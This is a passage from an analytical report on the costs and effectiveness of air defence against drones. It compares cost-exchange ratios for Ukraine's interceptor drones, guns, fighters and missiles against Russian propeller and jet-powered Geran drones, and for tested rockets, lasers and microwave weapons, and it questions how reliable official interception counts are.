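Heavy machine gun ammunition is cheap, so the formula's fixed-cost term matters most. Suppose a team and its truck cost $200,000 a year. If the team shoots down ten drones, each kill costs $20,000 plus ammunition, and the cost-exchange ratio is a little under 0.6. If only two drones come within its range, the ratio is nearly 3. Jamming equipment is also a fixed cost, and it can raise the kill rate of other weapons. According to *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Ukraine uses electronic warfare to steer drones into narrow corridors where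 interceptors have a better chance of catching them.

Russia responded mainly by launching more drones. According to Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, Ukraine's air force was reporting around 400 drones a month when the escalation began in summer 2024, then 700, 1,300 and 2,500, and nearly 7,500 in May 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). Each gun covers only a few kilometres. According to C4ISRNET, an American defence publication, the waves of attacks in mid-2025 overwhelmed Ukraine's missile defences faster than its allies could resupply them.

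### Interceptor drones

Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, by its own count, and in December and January its front-line units received more than 1,500 a day. C4ISRNET puts their price at $3,000 to $5,000 each. The Sting, one of the best-known models, costs about $2,300, according to Rushton. Officials have published several very different measures of how well these drones work.

| Official claim | Area and period | Who made it |
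|---|---|---|
| Over 60% of interceptor drones succeed | Average, late 2025 | President Zelensky |
| They account for one in three Russian aerial targets destroyed | Whole country, early 2026 | Air force |
| They account for over 70% of Shaheds shot down | Kyiv, February 2026 | Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief |
| They flew 6,300 sorties and destroyed over 1,500 drones | All drone types, February 2026 | Syrskyi |
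| They destroyed over 33,000 drones | All drone types, March 2026 | Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister |

The Kyiv figure is the most likely to mislead because it is a share of the drones that the defence shot down, not of those Russia launched, and it describes the country's best-protected city. The national share was less than half as high.

Syrskyi's figures imply about 24 kills per 100 sorties, far below Zelensky's 60%. Both can be right if on many sorties the pilot never finds the target and so doesn't attack. At the 60% rate, the cost-exchange ratio is the 0.19 calculated earlier for a $4,000 interceptor. If every sortie used up an interceptor, the cost per kill would be $16,800 and the ratio 0.48. Some interceptors that don't attack presumably return for another flight, so the true cost lies between these two results. In either case, Ukraine spends less on each kill than the drone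 cost Russia.

Fedorov and Syrskyi cannot have been counting the same activity. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) reports that Fedorov's March total of 33,000 was roughly double February's, which implies about 16,500 kills in February, eleven times as many as Syrskyi announced. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), a study by the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty, puts the increase in sorties from February to March at nearly 55%. That would make about 9,800 sorties in March, too few to destroy 33,000 drones. Fedorov was probably counting small drones shot down along the front. His total is little help in judging the defence of cities, since Russia launched fewer than 7,500 long-range drones even in its busiest month.

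Interception rates nevertheless peaked at around 95% in that month, May 2026, according to Rushton. At that rate, each hit cost Russia about $700,000. Interceptor drones surely contributed a good deal to the high rate, but the published figures do not separate their share from that of guns, missiles and jamming.

The commander of one interceptor unit told C4ISRNET that his main need was better radar, and that his pilots mostly flew by hand because the artificial intelligence features sometimes "just aren't working". Meduza describes interceptors whose software guides them over the last stretch, which requires less skill from the operator. Both kinds are probably in use. The difference matters most in large attacks, when skilled pilots run short.

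### Russia's replies to the interceptors

Decoys were Russia's cheapest response. C4ISRNET reports that foam and plywood decoys had grown to about a third of the drones in mass attacks by early 2026. In Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026), Ukraine's military intelligence says that Russia planned to make 60,000 long-range strike drones and 50,000 decoys during the year.

If a strike drone costs $35,000 and a decoy $5,000, that plan would cost Russia $2.35 billion. Destroying all 110,000 drones with $4,000 interceptors would cost Ukraine about $730 million at a 60% success rate, or about $1.85 billion at the 24% rate that the February sorties suggest. The cost-exchange ratios would be 0.31 and 0.79, respectively. Decoys therefore remove much of the defender's cost advantage, but Ukraine would still spend less than Russia, at least while interceptors stay this cheap and can reach every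 target.

Russia also changed the drones themselves. C4ISRNET reports that some carry rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilots of pursuing interceptors. Others carry air-to-air missiles, and according to the CSIS history, dummy missiles appeared within four months of the first real ones. In March 2026 a Geran flew with two FPV drones on its back for release in flight. The CSIS study of drone strikes mentions electronic countermeasures on Shaheds, but does not report how many drones carry them or how well they work. A jammer that cut an interceptor's video link would defeat any model steered by hand. Ukrainska Pravda reports that operators could steer about 30% of Russian drones in flight, and so route them around the defence.

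Each of these additions makes the drone more expensive but does little to erase the interceptor's cost advantage. If they cut a $4,000 interceptor's kill probability from 60% to 40%, the cost per kill rises from $6,667 to $10,000. The probability would have to fall below about 11% before the cost per kill exceeded the price of a $35,000 drone.

### Jet-powered Gerans

Jet engines were a more effective answer to interceptors. DroneXL (2026) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russia introduced the Geran-4 "as a countermeasure against the effectiveness of our interceptor" systems. The first jet-powered model, the Geran-3, reached 300 to 370 km/h. The Geran-4 reaches about 500 km/h and the Geran-5 about 600 km/h, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, gives slightly different figures in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing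 affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026): 450 to 500 km/h when cruising and up to 650 km/h near the target.

An ordinary Shahed flying at 185 km/h takes about eight minutes to cover 25 km, roughly the Sting's range, while a Geran-4 at full speed takes three. The new drones also fly at altitudes of four to seven kilometres, according to Advance.hr's Croatian report *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova* (2026), and many mobile gun teams cannot shoot that high. One crew near Kyiv told the Associated Press that it watched drone after drone pass beyond the range of its machine guns.

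A jet-powered Geran burns so much fuel at full power that on long flights it slows to about the speed of an ordinary Shahed, and interceptor drones can then catch it. Ukrainska Pravda says that Russia therefore often used these drones against cities a few hundred kilometres from the launch sites. In December 2025, DroneXL reported on a video of a $2,100 Sting interceptor catching a jet-powered Geran.

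Such catches show why the cost-exchange ratio is a poor guide to this round. If a $2,300 interceptor caught a jet once in 20 attempts, each kill would cost $46,000, which is probably still less than the jet costs. But a defender with time for three attempts would stop only about 14% of the jets.

Russia's production of jet-powered drones grew very quickly. Russia launched about 180 of them in 2025 and roughly 1,400 in the first half of 2026, according to an officer whom Euromaidan Press quotes. Monthly launches then rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, by Harasym and colleagues' count, and to 2,800 in August, by the air force's count in Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence estimated Russia's production capacity at up to 500 a month in May and about 3,000 by August. Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, said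 the drones were going almost straight from the factory to launch, so Russia probably had no large reserve.

The jets got through far more often than the propeller drones, but the defence improved during the autumn.

| Period | Jets launched | Share stopped | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, up to the 26th | over 2,730 | 55% | All jets, shot down or suppressed |
| October | – | nearly 60% | Geran-4 only |
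| October | – | about two thirds | All jets |
| November | 2,809 | 73% | Night attacks |
| Last week of November | about 1,100 | 77% | Jets shot down |
| Early December | – | at least 80% | All jets |

The September figures are Zelensky's, reported in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026) and *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) give different rates for October, perhaps because only Katola's covers every model. The November row comes from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), which adds up the air force's daily reports. The General Staff's figures for the last week of November are in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). That week's launch total is calculated from Vivdych's count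 of 255 jets that Ukraine did not shoot down. Drapatyi announced the December rate on the 6th.

Definitions vary, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but every source shows one. The outcome was still much worse than in the spring. In May, about 375 of 7,500 drones (5%) got through. In November, Ukraine did not shoot down 1,137 of 6,421 drones, according to Owl Insight's totals, which is about three times as many from a smaller attack. Of those 1,137, 747 were jets. United Nations figures in Fenbert show that civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95% higher than a year earlier, although ballistic missiles account for some of that increase.

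### What a jet costs Russia

The price of the jets is the least reliable figure in this round. Leaked documents provide a rough check on the estimate that the new models cost several times as much as the old ones. They list the Shahed-238, the Iranian drone on which Russia based the Geran-3, at $1.4 million. That is 3.7 times the $375,000 Iran first asked for a propeller-driven Shahed and 7.3 times the $193,000 Russia agreed to pay. Applied to a $35,000 Geran, these multiples give about $130,000 to $250,000, so the $140,000 assumed earlier is near the low end. Export prices are an unreliable guide to what a Russian factory spends, and cheap Chinese engines may have reduced the cost difference between the jet and propeller models.

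Jets are a better buy for Russia than ordinary Shaheds only if they get through often enough to make up for their higher price. In September the leak rate was 45% for jets and below 10% for ordinary Shaheds, so a jet delivered more hits per dollar if it cost less than about 4.5 times as much. By November, Owl Insight's totals give leak rates of 27% and 11%, which lower the break-even multiple to about 2.5. At $140,000 each, jets that month cost Russia about $526,000 per hit, compared with $324,000 for ordinary drones. The comparison is imprecise because some of the ordinary drones were decoys, which don't count as hits when they get through. Still, the figures suggest that Russia's price advantage from jets was shrinking. Drapatyi's December leak rates, 20% for jets and 5% or less for ordinary drones, are evidence against this, since they give a multiple of at least 4.

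Russia may accept a higher cost per hit because jets also tie up fighters and missiles and leave people less time to take cover. Its plans suggest that it finds the jets worthwhile. Zelensky expects Russia to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jets and loitering munitions, which can circle while they look for a target. According to Advance.hr, Ukraine has not published the documents behind this claim and Moscow has not confirmed it. At $140,000 each, November's 2,809 jets cost about $393 million, or $4.7 billion a year at the same rate. The $12 billion plan would be about two and a half times that.

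If Russia spent all of it on jets at that price, it could launch about 86,000 in the year. Even at December's 80% interception rate, about 17,000 would get through, nearly twice as many as in a full year at November's pace. Ukraine would have to intercept roughly 90% to keep the number getting through at November's level.

### Ukraine's faster interceptors

Russia's jet-powered Geran drones were too fast for the cheap part of Ukraine's air defence, which had made mass attacks affordable to resist. Surface-to-air missiles can still stop them, because they already shoot down cruise missiles, and a jet-powered Geran flies much like a small cruise missile. *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced* (Hoffmann, 2026) classes the Geran-4 and Geran-5 as low-cost cruise missiles, a third tier between cheap drones and expensive missiles.

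Ukraine has tried to counter jet-powered attack drones with faster interceptor drones. Its government accelerator, Brave1, gave 12 projects grants of up to €150,000 each for interceptors that could reach at least 450 km/h. In June, *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that at least two companies were testing jet-powered models, one of which had shot down a Geran, though it was a propeller-driven one. By late August, four interceptors for use against jet-powered drones were in field tests, and one jet-powered model, the Alexa Spatium, had entered service. Around the start of October, manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough interceptors and training the pilots could take up to six months.

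Price is the harder problem. Rakhmanin said that cheap versions cost $15,000 to $20,000, but that certified ones able to catch such fast drones cost $45,000 to $100,000. It is unclear whether he meant engines or complete interceptors. If he meant engines, the finished weapon would cost more. Russia makes turbojets in at least two factories and also buys them from China, while Ukraine can make them only in small numbers.

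Nobody has published a combat success rate for the new interceptors, so this estimate assumes the 60% kill probability of the older ones. At that rate, a $45,000 interceptor costs $75,000 per kill and a $100,000 one costs about $167,000. Against a $140,000 jet, the cost-exchange ratios are 0.54 and 1.2. The cheap versions would have ratios of 0.18 to 0.24 if they worked as well, but Rakhmanin's distinction between the two groups suggests they would not.

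The interception rate nevertheless rose from 55% to around 80% before these interceptors were available in large numbers. The New Voice of Ukraine says that aircraft and conventional air defence systems made most of the interceptions in September, and that by December F-16s alone made 40% of the kills. Katola reports that over 13 days in November Ukraine showed six ways of downing jets, including a laser, a ground robot and an F-16's cannon, though an adviser to the president said it was too soon to discuss mass production of the laser. The improvement in the autumn therefore probably came mostly from expensive weapons, which would mean that the leak rate fell while the cost per kill rose.

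### How the ratio moved

The table applies the cost-per-kill formula to each round, with an assumed kill probability of 90% for missiles and 60% for the new jet interceptors. The $200,000 price of an imported Shahed comes from a report cited in *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), published by Carleton University.

| Round | Price of attacking drone | Price of interceptor | Kill probability | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
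|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile against imported Shahed | $200,000 | $1 million | 90% | $1.1 million | 5.6 |
| Missile against Russian-made Geran | $35,000 | $1 million | 90% | $1.1 million | 32 |
| Interceptor drone, success rate as claimed | $35,000 | $4,000 | 60% | $6,667 | 0.19 |
| Interceptor drone, kills per sortie | $35,000 | $4,000 | 24% | $16,800 | 0.48 |
| Fighter's missile against jet | $140,000 | $500,000 | 90% | $556,000 | 4.0 |
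| Jet interceptor, lower price | $140,000 | $45,000 | 60% | $75,000 | 0.54 |
| Jet interceptor, higher price | $140,000 | $100,000 | 60% | $167,000 | 1.2 |

Russia gained most on price when it began making the drones at home, which raised the cost-exchange ratio for a missile from about 6 to 32 without any change in Ukraine's weapons. The $200,000 import price probably included fees for the right to build the drones, so the real shift may have been smaller. Ukraine's interceptor drones then brought the ratio below 1. Jet-powered drones pushed Ukraine back towards missiles, but at a ratio of about 4, because Russia now pays several times as much for each drone. If a jet-powered drone costs $250,000, the ratio for a missile fired from a fighter aircraft is 2.2.

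That row probably overstates what Ukraine spends on an average F-16 kill. Forty per cent of the 2,062 jets shot down in November comes to about 825. The United States makes about 137 AIM-9X missiles a month, so Ukraine can hardly have fired a new one for each kill. Older missiles from allied stocks, cannon fire and cheaper guided rockets presumably account for many of the kills. The table leaves out flying hours and wear on the aircraft, which would add to the cost.

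Ukraine may be unable to afford even a favourable ratio by itself. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, according to C4ISRNET. If both countries spent the same share of their economies on this contest, Ukraine could sustain only a ratio below about 0.1, half the best result in the table. Money and weapons from allies raise that limit, so the ratio Ukraine can sustain depends as much on decisions in other countries as on the price of interceptors. Konrad Muzyka, a Polish military analyst quoted by Meduza, expects the drones to become more expensive both to make and to destroy. That would hurt the poorer side more even if the ratio stayed the same.

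### How far to trust the counts

Ukraine's figures include more than shootdowns. The CSIS study's 90% includes drones that electronic warfare sent off course or that crashed with a fault. Zelensky's September total of 1,500 jets covers those that Ukraine "shot down or suppressed". In Vivdych's weekly figures, Ukraine shot down 77% of jets and "neutralized" 91% of other drones, and "neutralized" looks like a broader category. Part of the gap between jets and ordinary drones may therefore come from the way the General Staff counts them.

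Lost drones could make up a large part of the total, since an air force official claimed that electronic warfare stopped nearly half the Gerans on some nights. If Russia launches 100 ordinary drones, interceptor drones destroy 45 at $6,667 each, and another 45 are lost, the defence has spent about $300,000 to stop 90. That is $3,333 per drone, half the true cost of an interception. Leaving aside the cost of the jammers, the lower figure is fair if jamming caused the losses, but not if the drones would have failed anyway.

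Official interception rates also differ depending on who gives them. Drapatyi said in December that Ukraine stops 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, but his own General Staff had reported 91% a week earlier, and Owl Insight's totals for November give 89%. In late September, Zelensky put the rate for all drones during mass attacks at about 70%, while he and his air force gave 55 to 60% for jet drones. The lower figures are more credible, since most of them come with totals readers can check. Rewards may also inflate the counts. The Kyiv Independent, Fenbert's newspaper, has reported that units earn five times the usual points for downing a jet drone, which gives crews a reason to claim doubtful kills.

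Adding up daily reports also creates errors. Owl Insight lists at least 159 Russian missiles launched in November but at least 194 shot down, which is impossible. Its drone totals have no such obvious error, but they cover night attacks, and jet-powered drones often fly by day. That may explain why Vivdych's figures imply about 1,100 of these drones in one week, while Owl Insight counts 2,809 for the whole month.

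Meduza notes that much of the technical information comes from Ukrainian intelligence agencies, which are fighting an information war, but that photographs of wreckage, videos of interceptions and visible damage support the general picture. Russia's figures are much less useful. Its defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, a count Owl Insight considers heavily manipulated because social media users keep posting videos of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets. The ministry did not say how many drones got through, and Ukraine does not publish how many it launches, so nobody can calculate a leak rate for Russia's air defence from these numbers. The cost-exchange ratio of Ukraine's drone campaign also remains unknown.

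## Tests of cheaper weapons against drones

Ukraine improved its results against jet-powered drones in the autumn of 2026 mostly with fighters and missiles, which few countries could afford to use at that rate for long. Armies have been looking for years for cheaper ways to do the same job. *Air and Missile Defense at a Crossroads* (Rehberg and Gunzinger, 2018) proposed protecting American air bases with lasers, microwave weapons, guided shells and low-cost missiles, instead of firing a multimillion-dollar missile at each threat. Several weapons of these kinds have now been tested, and a few have also been used in combat.

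### Guided rockets

The laser-guided APKWS rocket has gone furthest from testing to combat. Reported prices vary. The National's *UK rushes low-cost drone interceptor missile into service to defend Gulf states* (2026) gives about $20,000, roughly the cost of the guidance kit without the rocket. United24 Media's *Ukraine turns F-16s into mass drone hunters* gives $30,000 to $31,000 in recent contracts, and Defense One's *Fighter jets are downing Iranian drones* (2026) cites $25,000 to $40,000. Against a $35,000 drone, the Defense One range gives a cost-exchange ratio of 0.7 to 1.1 if every rocket hits.

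In a March 2026 test, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Typhoon fighter hit a ground target with an APKWS guided rocket. In April, RAF test pilots fired the rocket at Banshee Whirlwind target drones over a range at Aberporth in Wales, according to Janes. BAE Systems, which makes the guidance kit, said it did 18 months of work in 42 days (Aviation Week, *Compressed Engineering Effort Got Typhoon, APKWS To Front Line*). By 17 May the RAF was flying the weapon on operations in the Middle East.

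The trial is good evidence that a Typhoon can aim and launch the rocket safely, but weak evidence about cost per kill, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK deploys new low-cost anti-drone system in the Middle East* does not report how many rockets were fired, how many hit, or at what range. If half the rockets hit, each kill takes an average of two $35,000 rockets, or $70,000, and the cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone is 2.

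Combat has added to the APKWS rocket's kills but provided no better estimate of its hit rate. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that American and coalition forces destroyed more than 325 Houthi drones between January 2024 and early 2025, over 200 of them in flight, and that this campaign gave APKWS its first air-to-air record. It does not give the rocket's share of those kills. TWZ's *Laser-guided rockets now primary anti-drone weapon for USAF jets in Middle East* shows that the US Air Force relied on the rocket, but US Central Command did not answer when Defense One asked whether it had seen wide use against Iran in 2026. In Shephard's *Rapid APKWS integration sparks “strong” demand from Typhoon customers*, BAE reports "operational use and success" on RAF Typhoons, though BAE sells the kit.

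The clearest gain from rockets is the number of shots a fighter can carry. An F-15E can carry 42 rockets along with eight air-to-air missiles, according to TWZ. In April 2024, an F-15E crew over the Middle East ran out of missiles while drones were still in the air. According to United24 Media, an F-16 can engage about six targets per flight with missiles, but can carry 28 or more rockets. At a 50% hit rate, 28 rockets would destroy 14 drones.

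Flying the aircraft may cost more than the rocket it fires. If a fighter costs $30,000 an hour to fly and shoots down two drones on a three-hour patrol, flying adds $45,000 to the cost of each kill. Two tests in 2026 used uncrewed aircraft instead of a fighter. In May, an MQ-9 Reaper, a large uncrewed aircraft, shot down aerial targets with the rocket (Small Wars Journal, *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth*, 2026). Later that year, a much smaller TRV-150 drone with three rocket pods intercepted several one-way attack drones at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida without landing to reload (Satam, *TRV-150 Drone Uses Three-Pod APKWS Launcher in Counter-UAS Test*, 2026). Cheaper launch aircraft would probably lower the cost per kill more than a cheaper rocket would, at least when drones are few and patrols are long.

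### Guns

An airburst shell explodes near a drone and scatters fragments, so it doesn't have to hit the drone as an ordinary bullet does. This should make each burst of fire more likely to destroy the drone without adding much to the price of the burst. The US Army plans to fire its 30-millimetre airburst shells from the Sgt. Stout, an armoured vehicle that carries a cannon and Stinger missiles, according to *Army Modernization* (2025), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. The report gives no hit rate or price per shell, so the saving is still only expected.

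Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, an automatic turret with a heavy machine gun, instead improves the aim. Its software predicts where bullet and drone will meet, and a person still authorises the shot. Siegel puts its price at about $150,000, so a turret has to shoot down five Gerans, at $35,000 each, to destroy drones worth more than itself. A hundred turrets would cost $15 million, less than four Patriot missiles at current prices, though each turret would protect only the few kilometres around it.

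The turret can engage targets flying at 200 to 800 km/h, according to a US Army paper cited by Siegel. That range would include the Geran-4. But the article also lists fast drones among the factors that can "significantly diminish" the turret's effectiveness, along with very small drones, bad weather, electronic warfare and built-up areas. Being able to track a target at 800 km/h evidently does not mean hitting it often.

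### The Coyote

The Army's $126,500 Coyote interceptor normally destroys itself with its target. In February 2026 its manufacturer, Raytheon, demonstrated a version called Block 3 Non-Kinetic that can return. It defeated several drone swarms during an Army exercise, and the operators recovered it for reuse, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. Raytheon has not identified the payload, but press reports generally describe it as a small microwave weapon.

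If the reusable version costs the same as the ordinary one, it has to defeat four $35,000 drones to cost less than they do. It might do that in a single flight against a swarm. Ten flights with four kills each would bring the cost to about $3,200 per kill, excluding fuel, repairs and crews. The actual cost per kill depends on how often the aircraft survives and returns, which cannot be determined from one exercise.

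The Army has committed to the Coyote family with a contract worth up to $5.04 billion for interceptors, launchers and radars through 2033. Combat results are hard to compare with the tests because the Pentagon did not publish what troops at its bases in Iraq and Syria fired.

### Lasers on the test range

Makers and governments advertise lasers by the price of a shot. The table gives figures for four lasers. The figures for Britain's DragonFire come from The Aviationist's *DragonFire Laser Weapon Engages High Speed Drones in Latest Test* (2025). Those for Israel's Iron Beam come from Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* and Zomer's *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (2026). Those for AeroVironment's LOCUST X3 come from Inside Unmanned Systems. Cook's *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (2026) gives the range of Ukraine's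 Blysk. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Laser | Power | Claimed cost per shot | Price | Range | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonFire | 50 kW | £10 | £316 million contract for the first systems | – | 10-second shot |
| Iron Beam | 100 kW | a few shekels | tens of millions of shekels each | up to about 10 km | several seconds |
| LOCUST X3 | 20 to 35 kW or more | under $5 | – | – | – |
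| Blysk | – | – | – | up to 1 km | – |

The claimed cost of £10 per shot is believable and, if anything, high. Yehoshua Kalisky, an Israeli researcher quoted by Globes, says that such lasers turn about 30% of their energy into the beam. At that efficiency, a 10-second shot from DragonFire uses less than half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs pence. The £10 must include something else, such as upkeep, but it clearly leaves out most of the £316 million.

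DragonFire has had the most orderly test programme. It fired at a static target in 2022 and at airborne ones in 2024, and in November 2025 the British government announced that the laser had shot down fast drones over the Hebrides range in Scotland. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones* says the drones "can fly up to 650km/h". That top speed is faster than a Geran-4, but the drones may have been flying more slowly when the laser hit them. The Royal Navy plans to fit the weapon to a destroyer by 2027, so it has no combat record yet. Carter's *Military Laser Weapons* reports that the US Navy has already put a laser called HELIOS on a destroyer. A warship suits a laser well because it generates plenty of electricity and can carry the cooling equipment.

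A laser's main limit is time, because it can engage only one drone at once. The table shows how many drones it could stop if they flew straight at it in a group and it needed five seconds to destroy each one and another five to find the next.

| Effective range | Drones at 185 km/h (Shahed) | Drones at 500 km/h (Geran-4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 19 | 7 |
| 3 km | 6 | 2 |
| 1 km | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are generous, because the beam weakens with distance and would take longer to burn a drone 10 km away than one nearby. A laser also needs a clear line of sight, and low-flying drones may stay hidden behind hills or buildings until they are close. Kalisky expects more powerful lasers to shorten the time per target, but they also produce more waste heat and need larger cooling equipment. Enough drones arriving together can therefore overwhelm a laser, and it takes fewer if they are jet-powered.

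### Lasers in the field

The US Army provides the most direct comparison between range and field results. It mounted 50-kilowatt lasers on Stryker armoured vehicles and sent four of them to the Middle East in February 2024 for soldiers to try (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Lasers had by then shot down drones in several demonstrations, but the soldiers' assessments found that laboratory and range results were "very different from the tactical environment", according to Laser Wars' *The Army Is Already Ditching Its Most Powerful Laser Weapon Yet*. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, told Congress about trouble with heat and with the amount of electronics in a constantly moving vehicle (Defense Daily, *Army Details Challenges With Stryker-Mounted 50KW Laser Prototypes Deployed To CENTCOM*).

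The Army replaced the Stryker version with a new programme, the Enduring High Energy Laser, and dropped a much larger 300-kilowatt laser. Yet Defense One reported in August 2025 that the Middle East results had given Army leaders the confidence to request about $679 million for production. Both accounts could be right if the soldiers found that the beam worked but the vehicle carrying it did not. Defense One's source, the Army's critical-technologies chief, thought that wide use depended on persuading commanders to give up some of their missiles.

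In October 2024, before the Iron Beam laser was finished, Israeli forces used an adapted version and smaller related lasers to shoot down about 40 drones launched by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. TWZ's *Israel's Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* reported the official confirmation the next year. These kills are the largest known combat record of any laser, but the record does not include the number of attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate a kill probability.

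The finished laser did less than the prototype. After trials in 2025, the Israeli armed forces received the first system that December, and the Israel Ministry of Defense called it operational in *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025). Three months later, dozens of Hezbollah drones were crossing Israel's northern border. Globes reported that some flew undisturbed until helicopters or soldiers with assault rifles shot them down. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military admitted on 12 March 2026 that the laser was not ready for regular use.

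Officials have given several explanations. The air force said in May that it needed 14 batteries to make a real difference. Officials at Rafael, the manufacturer, told Zomer in August that the system still needed adjustments, and by then the military had received only one. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, told Globes that the laser fires only at very short ranges and suffers in fog, dust storms and cloud. His description is hard to reconcile with the advertised 10 km, and he has less reason to flatter the weapon. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use* reported in November that production was making strong progress and that the military would use the laser more by the end of the year, alongside Iron Dome, Israel's short-range missile system. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026) had reported in July that the two worked together in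 a test. Pairing them makes sense because missiles still work in fog.

*Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran* (Cazalet, 2026) describes footage of the Blysk laser's kill in November, in which the drone, probably a Geran-4, loses height and crashes. At 500 km/h a Geran-4 crosses the laser's one-kilometre reach in about seven seconds, so the kill is an impressive result for the tracking system. But a weapon with that reach has to be placed very close to what it protects. Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser who announced the kill, called the technology "very complex and financially expensive".

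In August 2026 American soldiers used a laser to stop three small drones at the Mexican border. Lopez (2026), in *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, reports that the military linked them to drug cartels and treated them as surveillance drones. The case shows that the Army can now operate a laser outside a test range, though a hovering camera drone is a far easier target than a Geran. Operating one in the United States can also require closing airspace, as the authorities did over El Paso in February for tests of a counter-drone laser.

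### From five dollars a shot to the full cost

Iron Beam's price of "tens of millions of shekels" allows a rough estimate of the cost of a laser kill. The estimate assumes that one system costs 37 million shekels, or about $10 million at the 2024 exchange rate, and lasts ten years. A guess of $500,000 a year for crew and maintenance brings the fixed cost to $1.5 million a year. The estimate also assumes that each shot costs $5 and destroys a drone.

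| Drones shot down in a year | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150,005 | 4.3 |
| 43 | about $34,900 | 1.0 |
| 100 | $15,005 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | $1,505 | 0.04 |

The $5 hardly affects these results. They depend mainly on how many drones come within reach, which the attacker decides. If Israel bought 14 such systems, they would cost $21 million a year and together would have to shoot down 600 drones a year to bring the ratio down to 1. Against $350 FPV drones, one system would have to shoot down more than 4,000 a year to reach the same ratio.

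An army should also compare the laser's cost with that of the weapon it would replace. The Jerusalem Post reports that an Iron Dome interceptor costs tens of thousands of shekels. At 50,000 shekels each, or about $13,500, the laser saves money only if it shoots down more than about 110 drones a year. That many might attack a busy stretch of border, but a power station deep inside the country might go years without an attack. The army can at least move unused interceptors to wherever the next attack comes.

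### Microwave weapons

A microwave weapon's beam is wide, so it avoids the laser's main limit, the need to aim precisely at one spot. Leonidas, which defeated 49 drones in August 2025, passed a second test that December by disabling a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Inside Unmanned Systems describes this as the first known case of its kind.

So far the public record of Leonidas consists of demonstrations. The Army has moved prototypes into operational evaluation, and the Pentagon decided in 2026 to send lasers and microwave weapons to five American bases by the end of the year, according to Forecast International's *Rising Demand for Directed Energy C-UAS as Drone Threat Spreads Beyond Battlefield* (2026). These weapons have not yet had the kind of field trial in which the Stryker laser performed poorly. The Leonidas reports give no purchase price, but the laser's cost of $1.5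 million a year can serve as a stand-in. At that cost, a weapon that stopped one swarm of 49 drones in a year would cost about $30,600 per drone, a little less than each drone's price. A laser with the same budget could also shoot down 49 drones in a year, but it could hardly do so in one attack.

The wide beam is also the main danger to the defender. Jammed receivers usually recover when the jamming stops, but a strong microwave pulse can upset or permanently damage almost any unshielded electronics in its path, including radios, friendly drones and passing aircraft. The beam's intensity falls with the square of distance, so a friendly drone halfway to the target is exposed to four times the intensity that reaches the target.

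Antennas also leak some energy to the sides. If the leakage is a thousandth as strong as the main beam and the weapon can disable a drone 1 km away, then by the same square law, equipment about 30 metres to the side receives as much energy as that drone. The real distance depends on the antenna. Military equipment often has shielding, but a nearby generator or civilian vehicle may not. Crews can keep the beam pointed at the sky and clear friendly aircraft out of the way first, but a fast attack may not leave time for this.

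A microwave weapon is hard to combine with interceptor drones, the cheapest weapon against propeller-driven Shaheds, because its pulse can also disable friendly electronics in the beam. A defender could accept losing some interceptors. If a pulse that stops 49 attackers also brings down three $4,000 interceptors, the collateral cost is $12,000, or about $245 per attacker. But damage to the electronics of a single fighter parked in the beam could easily cost more than the attacking swarm did.

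## Cases of jamming that disabled the defender's own equipment

Jammers can also disable friendly electronics. Armies already use thousands of jammers and often leave them on for hours. A drone that loses its link in flight may crash before the jamming stops.

### Why jamming affects both sides

A receiver picks up everything on its frequency and can recover a message only while the wanted signal stands out from the rest, which jamming makes louder. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer who compares a drone's link to a song from a speaker. His unit can drown it out with a bigger speaker, or play a second rapper at the same speed so that nobody can follow the first.

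As a rule of thumb, a link fails once the noise at the receiver exceeds the signal. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, just as the intensity of a microwave beam does, so the comparison at a drone is:

noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

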